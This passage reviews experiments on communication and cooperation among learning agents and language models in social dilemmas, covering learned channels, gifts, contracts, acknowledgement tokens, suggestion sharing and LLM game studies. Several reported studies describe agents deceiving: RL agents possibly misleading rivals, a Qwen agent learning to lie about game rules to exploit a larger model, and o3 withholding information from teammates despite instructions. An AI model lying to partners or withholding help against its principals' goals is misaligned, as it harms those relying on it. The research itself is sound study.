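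Agents that had to send their plans earned the most and shared rewards most equally in all three settings. When sending was optional, they did just as well in the cooperative setting, and they mostly sent messages in the first few steps, when communication mattered. In the competitive and mixed settings, optional messages led to lower joint reward and more inequality, at least when agents couldn't see how crowded the resources were.

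The competitive setting, however, is not a social dilemma. With five agents on each resource, everyone earns 0.2 per step, for a joint reward of 2, and an agent that switches gets nothing. The even split is therefore both an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. The agents' interests still conflict because each benefits from keeping rivals away. If four agents use one resource and six use the other, the four earn 0.4 each, twice as much as before, while the six earn nothing and joint reward falls to 1.6.

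Some agents received much more than an even share, which is about 20 over an episode. When agents could see how crowded the resources were, the highest individual return was 59.4 with optional messages, 21.6 with compulsory messages and 21.4 with none. Talamini and colleagues suggest that these agents used messages to trick the others. In the test episode they show, agents often sent messages when changing their preference and less often when confirming it.

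That is weak evidence of deception, since it comes from a single episode, and agents with no use for messages might also speak at unhelpful moments. When agents couldn't see how crowded the resources were, the highest individual return was 69.4 without messages and 49.8 with optional messages, so an agent can earn a high return without misleading anyone. There is better evidence that compulsory disclosure of true plans worked well, but someone has to enforce it, and such messages are no longer cheap talk.

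### Channels among agents that already have a reason to help

*Learning to Communicate and Collaborate in a Competitive Multi-Agent Setup* (Siedler, 2023) reports a large gain from a one-bit channel. Three agents steer ships that collect floating plastic. Each ship can receive a 0 or a 1 from its nearest neighbour if that neighbour is within 100 metres. The control uses the same network, with the signal fixed at 0. An episode ends early if a ship leaves the area or hits another.

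An agent earns 1 for each piece of plastic it collects. Each collected piece also brings a team reward of 0.01 times the number of pieces the least successful ship has collected so far. The agents therefore had a reason to help that ship before they got a channel, so the experiment doesn't test selfish agents.

| Average per episode | No channel | Channel | Rise as reported | Rise over no channel |
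|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reward | 401 | 606 | 34% | 51% |
| Local reward (pieces collected) | 138 | 182 | 24% | 32% |
| Global reward (worst-off ship) | 148 | 250 | 41% | 70% |
| Length in steps | 114 | 209 | not reported | 82% |

The reported percentages divide each gain by the higher figure, so they understate the rise over the control. But episodes lasted much longer with the channel, and the ships collected less per step, about 0.9 pieces compared with 1.2. Plastic may have become scarcer towards the end of long episodes. Much of the gain probably came from ships avoiding collisions or staying inside the area longer, which helps every ship and creates no conflict.

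Siedler concludes that the signal 1 came to mean "move away" and 0 "follow me". After a 1, about 61 per cent of the classified responses were moves away from the sender. However, ships had slightly less plastic nearby when they sent a 1 than when they sent a 0 (78 pieces compared with 82), and ships could see each other's positions. The receiving ships might have moved away for those reasons, so the experiment would need to change the signal to show that they were responding to it.

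In *Gossip Agents*, the agents do face a social dilemma, and the design makes it possible to separate the effect of sharing information from most of the effect of the reward. Ten deep Q-learners play Harvest and form opinions of each other by a fixed rule. For example, an agent lowers its opinion of another if it sees that agent take one of the last two apples in view. At every step, each agent's reward includes its reputation, a number between −1 and 1. Agents either keep their opinions to themselves or average them with those of nearby agents or the whole group.

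The average return fell to about 50 apples per agent without reputations but rose above 110 with them, even when agents didn't share opinions. Sharing opinions added less to the return, but it made groups harvest more sustainably and reduced the differences between training runs. When agents shared opinions with the whole group, returns were highest but less equal, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation then had nowhere to escape the time-out beam.

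The size of the reputation reward helps explain this. A single step with a perfect reputation is worth as much as an apple, and agents collect only about 50 to 110 apples in an episode. Even without sharing, the program calculates the reward by averaging everyone's private opinions, so each agent already receives information through its payoffs. The comparison also adds to what agents see, since other agents' colours now show the observer's opinion of them. The reward may therefore not account for the whole rise from 50 to 110.

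The same method in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents raised cooperation from almost nothing to about 95 per cent of rounds, however widely agents shared opinions. Defecting earns 1 more per round in that game. But among cooperators, a habitual defector ends up with a reputation near −1 and a cooperator with one near 1, a difference of 2 per round in reputation reward. The reputation reward therefore changes the game so that cooperating earns more. The agents always pass on their true opinions, so the experiments don't test gossip from agents that could gain by lying.

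### Channel or added reward?

The table separates what agents gained from exchanging information from what they gained when the designers changed the reward.

| Experiment | Effect of the channel or of sharing | Effect of a changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | almost no coordination in the control | higher joint reward than the control, with the same channel |
| Orzan and colleagues | more cooperation if all are uncertain, deception if some know more | not the object of the test; a training term encouraged signalling |
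| Talamini and colleagues | optional messages help mainly when interests agree; compulsory true ones help in every setting | the three settings differ in their rewards |
| Siedler | 32% more plastic per episode | not separated, as all agents had the team reward |
| *Gossip Agents* | more sustainable harvesting, smaller gain in return | return more than doubles without sharing |

The control experiment by Jaques and colleagues is the only test of selfish agents given a learned channel with no other additions in Cleanup and Harvest. They found no sign that the channel helped, but they used only one learning algorithm, from 2016, and did not compare the learned messages with scrambled ones. Results from the public goods game suggest that a channel might help more when agents can immediately use information that none of them has in full.

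Few if any studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have trained agents with a bare learned channel in Cleanup, Harvest or Melting Pot, a larger collection of social games that includes versions of both. Current benchmarks often leave communication out. In *OpenSocialJax*, groups of five language-model agents play versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, without being able to message each other. As the agents learned the rules, fewer of them did the cleaning, and every group eventually used up its apples in the Harvest version. A channel might help such agents share the cleaning or agree on limits on harvesting, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

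## Experiments with messages that carry reward, advice or commitments

The proof that messages cannot sustain help in the one-shot donation game assumes that messages do not change the payoffs and that each agent learns only from its own reward. In the experiments below, messages either transfer reward between agents or change what the agents learn from, so the proof does not apply.

### What a promise of 1.5 is worth

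Suppose each agent in the donation game promises, "If you help me, I will give you 1.5 of my reward." If the environment enforces both promises, helping changes the helper's reward by $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$. An agent then gets 2 for helping and 1.5 for refusing if its partner helps, and 0.5 for helping and 0 for refusing if its partner refuses. Both agents therefore help, the transfers cancel out, and each gets 2. Any transfer between 1 and 3 would work, since helping takes 1 from the helper's reward and adds 3 to the partner's.

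If nothing enforces the promise, the agent decides separately whether to transfer the promised reward. Once its partner has helped, the agent is 1.5 better off keeping the reward. A partner that learns this will ignore the promise, so the promise becomes cheap talk with no effect.

### Gifts without a promise

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents pay each other but not commit to paying. They put ten deep Q-learners in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues and added an action that splits a reward of 1 among all agents within range. They tried three rules for who pays:

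- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1 each time.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away up to 40 per episode but can't keep any of it.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent can give away 1 for every two apples it has collected.

Without gifts, returns collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as Perolat and colleagues had found. The same happened with both kinds of budget. With zero-sum gifts, returns dipped only slightly and reached their final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other groups.

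Lupu and Precup attribute much of this effect to agents learning to exclude rivals, rather than to agents rewarding each other for restraint. Early in training, agents often act at random, so they give gifts by accident. A zero-sum gift reduces the giver's reward by 1 if anyone is in range, and an agent can avoid this loss by first removing the others with its time-out beam. These agents therefore learned early to aim the beam, and they were already good at excluding rivals when apples became scarce.

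Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams for partly trained agents, those from the zero-sum group harvested more sustainably than the others between episodes 1,500 and 3,000. The difference later disappeared, and by the end of training the agents had almost stopped giving gifts.

A selfish agent has little reason to give in this game. The environment carries out each gift, but nothing makes the receiver reciprocate, so a defector keeps the gift. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting reciprocity would require agents to recognise those that take without giving, but their agents couldn't tell each other apart. The paper on formal contracts described next cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

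### Contracts that everyone has to sign

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added a contract stage before the game. One agent proposes a contract, which sets how much reward will move between agents depending on the state and their actions, and can include a payment on signing. If all the others accept, the program adds these payments to the rewards for the rest of the game. If anyone refuses, they play the original game. Payments always sum to zero across agents.

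The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector pays the other player 1.5. With two players, this is the same contract as the promise above, because a fine for refusing to help transfers the same net amount as a payment for helping.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can remove the conflict between individual and joint reward. If agents observe everything and can write any contract up to a certain size, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible joint reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

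The donation game shows why. Without a contract, both agents get 0. The proposer can write a contract that heavily fines any refusal to help and charges its partner 2 for signing. Both then help, the proposer gets 4, and the partner gets 0. The partner gains nothing by signing, but refusing can't be an equilibrium. If it refused, the proposer would charge slightly less than 2 to get it to sign. Any charge below 2 could be raised slightly and still be accepted, so the proposer would have no best offer.

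Joint reward therefore reaches its maximum of 4, but the proposer receives the entire gain. Christoffersen and colleagues note that capping payments could make the outcome fairer but might reduce joint reward. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can propose contracts.

The veto prevents free riding. If a contract covered only the agents that signed it, an agent in Cleanup could refuse to sign and still eat the apples that the others' contract made possible. With the veto, its refusal cancels the contract for everyone. Payments are also essential in Cleanup, because an agent asked to clean while others eat would not agree to a commitment that gave it nothing in return.

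In the experiments, the designers decided what each contract paid for, and the agents chose only the amount $\theta$.

| Game | What the contract pays for | Range of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with $n$ players | a defector pays the others | 0 to $n$ |
| Public goods | an agent pays for each unit it doesn't invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | an agent pays for taking an apple where few are left | 0 to 10 |
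| Cleanup | the others pay for each piece of waste an agent removes | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | an ambulance pays cars to let it pass | 0 to 100 |

In the public goods game, each agent invests up to 1 unit, and the group splits 1.2 times the total investment equally. With $N$ agents, investing one unit changes an agent's own reward by $1.2/N - 1 + \theta$, which is positive only if $\theta$ exceeds 0.4 for two agents or 0.85 for eight.

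Christoffersen and colleagues used PPO to train groups of two, four and eight agents with contracts, five times each. They compared these agents with selfish agents, agents that could give gifts, and a central controller that chose everyone's actions to maximize joint reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest joint reward at every group size, while selfish and gifting agents ended up at the inefficient equilibrium.

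In larger Cleanup groups, ordinary training with contracts did worse, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, agents learned to play under randomly imposed contracts. Their playing policies then stayed fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, joint reward in Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge roughly matched or exceeded that of the central controller, except in Harvest with two agents. There, the agents rarely got in each other's way, and selfish agents did best.

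The agents could match the controller and still fall short of the optimum, because the controller may have learned poorly. It has to choose among all combinations of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. The designers had also identified which behaviour to reward, so the agents only had to learn how much reward to transfer. In the last stage of training, only two randomly chosen agents at a time decided whether to accept a contract, so the eight-agent groups are a weak test of unanimous consent.

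The program carries out the agreement, as it does with accepted proposals in the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues. A signatory can still defect, but it must pay the fine. Under the contract for 1.5 in the donation game, a signatory that defects against a helping partner ends up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by helping. A selfish agent would be willing to propose such a contract, and the others lose nothing by signing. Agents with separate owners would need an outside party that could observe their actions and collect the payments.

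### Tokens of acknowledgement

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extend a protocol called MATE that they first presented in 2022. Each agent estimates its future return $V$ and uses it to judge whether things are going at least as well as expected. After every step of the game:

1. An agent checks whether $r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}} \ge 0$, where $r$ is its reward for the step.
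2. If so, it sends a token worth $x$ to each neighbour, which counts as reward for the neighbour.
3. The neighbour runs the same check with $x$ added to its own reward. It replies with $+x$ if it passes and $-x$ if it doesn't.
4. Each agent learns from its game reward plus the largest token and the smallest reply it received.

A single dissatisfied neighbour is therefore enough to penalize an agent. An agent gives up no reward when it sends a token, so the protocol adds new reward, much as the influence reward did. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this fundamentally changes the game.

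In the donation game, suppose agents pass the check after mutual help or after exploiting a partner, but not otherwise. With mutual help, each learns from $2 + 2x$. An exploiter learns from $3 - x$ and the exploited helper from $-1 + x$. Helping is then at least as good as refusing if $x \ge 1$. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives the general condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma,

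$$x \ge \max\left\{P - S,\ \frac{T - R}{3}\right\}.$$

The assumption about mutual refusal is doubtful, though, because two agents that expect 0 and get 0 also pass the check and would then reward each other for doing nothing.

Phan and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times, with $x = 1$ unless stated otherwise. They excluded the tokens from joint reward so that they wouldn't inflate the scores. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE did about as well as LOLA and LIO, a method in which each agent learns how much reward to give the others. Ordinary learners and gifting agents ended in mutual defection. So did agents using a simpler MATE check that compared the current reward only with past rewards, which suggests that the estimate of future return is essential.

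MATE also achieved the highest joint reward in the Coin Game with two and four players. In Harvest with six agents, it did about as well as ordinary learning. With twelve, it reached the highest joint reward and kept it, while the other methods' results declined later in training.

These results depend on the token's value, $x$. In the four-player Coin Game, only $x = 1$ worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to move away and collected the coins itself. In Harvest with $x = 4$, most agents earned more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by picking apples. With $x = 0.25$, tokens were too small to discourage greedy harvesting.

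The right token value also depends on the size of the game's payoffs. If all payoffs in the donation game were ten times larger, the token would have to be worth at least 10. *MEDIATE* (2024) is designed to remove the need to choose a value in advance. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* introduces DRIVE, in which an agent that passes the check reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. With two agents, the program adds the reply to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's.

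If an exploited helper has averaged −1, its reply to an exploiter that reports 3 is −4. This swaps their rewards, leaving the exploiter with −1 and the helper with 3. Since $R > S$ and $T > P$ in every Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is then better whichever action the other agent takes, whatever the scale of the rewards. The penalty is smaller when exploitation has only just begun. If the helper has averaged 2, its reply is −1, which leaves the exploiter with 2, the same as it would get by helping.

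The table compares the rewards that agents learn from in the donation game under the different schemes.

| Scheme | Both help | Helps alone | Refuses a helper | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Binding payment of 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MATE with $x = 1$ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DRIVE after lasting exploitation | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Under MATE and DRIVE, the agents' own training code enforces the exchange, so an agent's owner could remove the exchange from the code. A DRIVE agent could also understate its reward. An exploiter that reports −1 instead of 3 would get a reply of 0 and keep its gain.

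Phan and colleagues tested three ways for one agent to deviate from MATE: ignoring the protocol, sending no tokens, or disregarding the replies. In the four-player Coin Game, each deviation lowered joint reward, and ignoring the protocol lowered it most, but the group still did better than ordinary learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, none of the deviations made a noticeable difference.

The MATE experiment reports results for the group, not the deviator's own return, so it doesn't show whether the deviator gained by deviating. In the two-player donation game, an agent that ignores the protocol gets 3 instead of 2 while its partner still helps. But the partner no longer receives tokens, so it should learn to refuse too, which would leave both with 0. In a larger group, the others can keep exchanging tokens and cooperating, which makes free riding more attractive. A selfish owner therefore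 has a reason to adopt MATE only if its agent's participation affects whether the others cooperate.

### Advice that changes the learning rule

In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2024) keep the game's rewards unchanged but have each agent learn a suggested policy for every other agent as well as a policy for itself. Each agent repeatedly sends the others its suggestions for them and its own action probabilities in the states it has visited. It then tries to raise its own return as if the others would follow its suggestions, with one penalty for differences between its policy and what the others suggest to it, and another for differences between its suggestions and what the others do.

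A simplified version of the donation game shows how this works. Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 helps and $s$ the probability that agent 2 suggests to it. Both incur a penalty of $k$ times the squared difference. Agent 2 gains 3 when agent 1 helps, so it picks $s$ to maximize $3s - k(s - p)^2$, which gives

$$s = p + \frac{3}{2k}.$$

Agent 1 loses 1 by helping, so it picks its new probability $p'$ to maximize $-p' - k(p' - s)^2$, which gives

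$$p' = s - \frac{1}{2k} = p + \frac{3 - 1}{2k}.$$

The probability of helping rises because the benefit of 3 exceeds the cost of 1, and help raises joint reward under the same condition. The suggestion thus gives agent 1 the information about its partner's reward that an independent learner lacks. With $k = 5$, agent 1 helps 20 percentage points more often after each exchange, until the suggestion reaches its maximum of 1 and $p$ settles at 0.9.

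Jin and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the joint return after an update. The bound takes the old joint return, adds what each agent would expect to gain if everyone followed that agent's suggestions, and subtracts terms for how much the policies changed and how far they differ from the suggestions. If agents act as others suggest, their separate expected gains add up to an estimate of the joint gain. Another subtracted term generally stays positive even when policies and suggestions match perfectly, so the bound doesn't guarantee that every update raises joint return.

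Jin and colleagues tested the method in small versions of Cleanup and Harvest, in a navigation task, and in a game where predators decide whether to approach a prey. With two predators, the predator game has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents learned to cooperate almost all the time. Across the four games, with five runs each, the method's joint return roughly matched or exceeded that of methods that share value estimates or policy parameters. It sometimes exceeded that of agents with a central value function trained on the sum of all rewards. Those agents are the closest comparison to reward sharing, since Jin and colleagues did not test agents that send each other their rewards directly.

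When they removed the penalties, performance fell sharply, so learning to make suggestions was not enough by itself. The best penalty weight may vary a lot between games, since they used 1,000 in Cleanup and 0.1 in Harvest. They argue that suggestions reveal less than sharing rewards or full policies would, but agents also send their action probabilities for the states they visit, which reveals much of their policy.

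Each of these agents receives only its own game reward but also has to move towards what benefits others, so it is not self-interested in the sense used for independent learners. Jin and colleagues derive this rule from the goal of maximizing joint return, and nothing outside the agents enforces it. In the simplified example with $k = 5$, two agents that follow the rule get 1.8 each. If one drops the penalty on its own policy and stops helping, but keeps advising its partner to help, it gets 2.7 and its partner gets −0.9. A selfish agent would therefore give advice but ignore the advice it receives. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes truthful suggestions and propose reputation systems or incentives for honesty as future work.

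## Agents that already share a language: experiments with language models and people

In the experiments on learned channels, agents had to work out what their symbols meant before messages could help them. People and language models already know what "I will cooperate" means. They also have habits about promises, since people often keep their word even if they would earn more by breaking it, and language models learned to write from text in which people do so.

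Most of the language models in these experiments were not trained on reward from the game. They read the rules and past scores in a prompt. Their behaviour shows how messages can affect players that already understand each other, but it is only indirect evidence about agents that learn from their own reward.

### One word in a Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play three rounds of a Stag Hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. In one condition, each model could broadcast a single word of its choice before acting. The table shows how often the models chose to hunt the stag.

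| Group | No messages | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

Suppose a model assigns probability $q$ to each of the other three hunting the stag, independently. Joining them has a higher expected reward than not joining only if $10q^3 > 3$, which requires $q$ above about 0.67. Apparently, $q$ never got that high among four different models without messages, and a single word was enough to raise it above that level.

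As in the two-player Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hare hunter gains nothing by lying, so this game is about as favourable to cheap talk as a game can be. The result fits the theory of coordination games, but it doesn't show that a one-word message would help in games where players gain by lying.

Models with the channel also received an extra instruction to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others. That instruction might have made them more likely to hunt the stag even if no messages had reached them. A group with the same instruction but scrambled messages would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the messages.

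### More contributions, lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game with fines. In each of ten rounds, four models received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token returned 0.4 to the model that contributed it and 1.2 to the other three combined. Afterwards, a model could spend a token to take three tokens from another.

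With messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. If the contribution rate is the share of tokens that went into the pot, each model should have earned

$$200 + 120 \cdot 0.48 = 258 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 200 + 120 \cdot 0.71 = 285$$

before fines. Punishment therefore seems to have taken about 73 tokens per model without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou report that models which signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. An experiment that measured only contributions would have counted this as a success for communication.

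When they raised the multiplier to 4, contributions went from 55 to 100 per cent with messages, and payoffs rose slightly, from 457.9 to 480. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, each contributed token returns exactly 1 to its contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

Under the stated rules, full contribution at a multiplier of 4 would earn each model 800 tokens over ten rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou describe the outcome with 480 tokens as optimal, which is hard to reconcile with those rules, so the payoffs call for some caution.

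GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an older test of communication in a shared commons. Groups of language models harvested a common resource and could discuss its use. Piatti and colleagues also ran the simulation without discussion, and concluded from those runs that communication was critical to cooperation. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and *OpenSocialJax*, which has a similar commons, doesn't test messages.

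### Steadier play, and more cooperation in some models

Talk can also make players more consistent, which is different from making them cooperate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Pairs of copies of the same model played a game for ten rounds without knowing when it would end. In half of the pairs, each player sent one sentence before every action.

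The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) and Harmony, in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. Across all games, players changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. A player that always defects never changes its action, so this measure alone does not show how high the joint reward is. Cooperation has to be checked separately, as in the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the reward per round is 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

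| Model | Changes of action | Cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 85% → 13% | 44% → 91% | 1.98 → 2.87 |
| Granite 3.3 | 95% → 24% | 48% → 76% | 2.17 → 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 44% → 22% | 72% → 82% | 2.58 → 2.72 |
| Falcon 3 | 52% → 36% | 70% → 80% | 2.61 → 2.74 |

All four models cooperated more with messages, but most of the gain came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, most copies of these two models switched action every round, even in Harmony, where players have no motive to defect. Qwen players in Harmony earned 2.37 per round out of a possible 5 without messages and 4.68 with them. The messages therefore corrected a problem unrelated to any conflict of interest, and this correction probably accounts for much of the improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma too.

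The average rise in cooperation was also similar across the games, at 23 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 19 in Harmony. If messages worked mainly by overcoming the temptation to defect, they should matter most in games where that temptation exists. The prompts always labelled the cooperative action A, so a growing preference for the first option would also appear as a rise in cooperation.

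Lorè and colleagues then replayed saved games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message cut the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Four unrelated sentences, including "The sky is blue", cut it by 7.4 points. In Falcon, the unrelated sentences had as large an effect as the real message. So some of the immediate effect comes from having any text at all. But when the same unrelated sentences appeared to come from the partner, they increased switching in all four models, so the models also respond to what a partner seems to say.

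The effect also depended on how the prompt described the game. Messages made play less steady in five of 96 combinations of model, game and description, and in all five the prompt described the game as a social or team interaction.

### What happens when language models learn from reward

The experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) come closest to the question of individual and joint reward, because they train language models by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, the agents can converse freely. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange one message each, then both say how many coins they want. If their demands add up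 to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

Joint reward is highest, at 100, when the agent with the winning hand takes all ten coins. If both agents demand all ten, each gets five, and the joint reward is $50 + 5 = 55$. The agent with the losing hand thus gains 5 by demanding the coins and reduces its partner's reward by 50. In the terms of the donation game, a weight above 0.1 on its partner's reward would be enough to make it let the partner take them all.

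Agents trained on their own reward still became greedy. They told each other their hands honestly, then both demanded all ten coins. Honesty didn't reduce either agent's reward, because each planned to make that demand regardless of what it heard. Neither used the information to raise joint reward.

The table shows what different trained agents earned per round when paired with each other. All of them started from the same small Qwen model.

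| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on their own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| One trained on joint reward, one on its own | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| One trained with Advantage Alignment, one on its own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

When the agents could always communicate, changing the reward they learned from raised their result from 55 per cent of the maximum to nearly 100 per cent. The reward also mattered more than cheap talk in the negotiation game with learned symbols. But agents that valued the joint reward were again easy to exploit.

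Piche and colleagues also trained selfish agents in a game without messages, and these became greedy too. Greedy pairs got about 65 per cent of the best joint reward in that game, compared with 55 per cent in the game with messages. The game without messages also had three kinds of items and let both agents see all the values, so the difference can't be attributed to the messages. A clean test would remove the messages from Trust-and-Split and change nothing else.

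Piche and colleagues tested language models from several families in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without messages. Every model began with more than the greedy payoff and drifted towards defection as it learned from its own reward. A language model that cooperates after talking in an experiment without training might therefore stop cooperating once it is trained on reward.

Agents also stopped being honest when lying increased their reward. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that did not learn and used little reasoning. The Qwen agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model accepted the false claim and asked for less. An opponent that kept learning would have had a reason to stop believing such messages.

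Advantage Alignment, like LOLA, is a form of opponent shaping. When an agent has recently done better than expected, the method strengthens those of its actions that also help the partner, or weakens them if it has done worse. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. However, the method needs information about the partner's rewards during training, and two of its eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The Advantage Alignment agents had the same communication channel as the selfish ones, so their better result came from how they learned.

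### Unanswered requests

Shared language and a shared goal don't guarantee that agents will help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a language model in a game where each held different pieces of information. To complete a task, an agent had to collect four particular pieces, which it could request from the others. An agent that sent a piece kept a copy, so it lost nothing by sharing. Each agent had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue.

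A simple program that requested, sent and submitted everything at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many, o3-mini 50 per cent, and o3, a more capable model from the same company as o3-mini, only 17 per cent. Across the eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

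To find out what went wrong, Yadav and colleagues had a program handle one half of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the program made all the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and some other models withheld information.

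The results for o3-mini suggest a further cause. In the normal game, the model answered about 95 per cent of requests and completed half of the possible tasks, but its score fell to 17 per cent when the program made the requests. The automatic requests might have been more than the model could handle, so a low score in that condition would not always mean reluctance to help. However, Yadav and colleagues also found that the agents' private notes contained explicit reasoning for withholding information, and a small bonus for each truthful reply improved the models that had shared too little.

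A purely selfish agent in this game is indifferent between sending and withholding, so a tiny conflict or bonus could change its choice. The failure resembles cases where agents with the same reward didn't use the channels they had learned, though here the agents already knew the language. Because every group could send messages, the experiment doesn't show how much the messages helped.

### Slow reactions

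Cooperation between language models can also depend on how quickly they can respond. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of models play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could change its action every second for a minute. Each change took effect and became visible to the partner after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents sent each other no messages, so the "communication delays" in the title are delays in their actions.

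Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. It fell at first because the delay made defection more profitable. Exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points per second, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, so a defector gained an extra 2 points per second until the partner's retaliation took effect, or at least 10 points with a 5-second delay. In one trial, a model took its partner's lack of retaliation for patience and defected.

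Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer cycles of retaliation. With a 20-second delay, however, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds, the reply after 40, and the next reply only as the trial ends, so longer trials might show less recovery. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain, because the team ran ten trials per delay with two models, both instructed to act as highly agreeable characters. The result suggests that in experiments with messages, fast replies could matter as much as what agents say, because a promise to reciprocate deters defection only if the response comes soon enough.

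### People in repeated dilemmas

The evidence that talking helps people cooperate is much stronger than the evidence for learned channels. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Balliet to support their view that communication is among the strongest aids to cooperation in social dilemmas. On average across the experiments in the meta-analysis, talking before the game worked about as well as talking throughout it.

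One reason is that people make promises during discussion and then tend to keep them. A player who dislikes breaking promises has different payoffs from those in the table. In the donation game, refusing to help saves 1, so a player who would give up more than 1 to avoid breaking a promise will help after promising to, even in a single round. The promise is then partly binding, so proofs that cheap talk fails between selfish agents don't cover this case. An independent learner has no such dislike unless its reward penalizes breaking promises.

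Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talking still helps people cooperate when their partner is an AI. Their 234 participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Most knew they were playing against GPT-5.2, while one group played against other people.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | none | 45.3% |
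| AI | before the first round | 81.2% |
| AI | before every round | 83.2% |
| Person | before every round | 69.0% |

A single chat raised mutual cooperation by about 36 percentage points, and participants' own cooperation rose from 49 to 84 per cent. The AI opened with cooperation in nearly every game in all conditions, so the messages mainly changed people's behaviour. About 40 per cent of participants appeared to always defect without chat, but almost none did with it. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

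A weakness of this comparison is that the group without chat played at a laboratory in Birmingham, while the groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos expect little difference between the two student populations, and a 36-point gap seems too large for location alone to explain. The evidence for a gap between human and AI partners is weaker, because that comparison also involves both laboratories, and people had 40 seconds to chat with each other but 120 with the AI.

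The payoffs and the chance of continuing came from *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), an earlier experiment with people. Anwar and Georgalos report that chat before the game raised cooperation in that experiment by 53 percentage points when players had the best available information about each other's actions. When that information was noisier, players needed to keep talking to maintain high cooperation. Cleanup is closer to the noisier case because agents see only part of the map.

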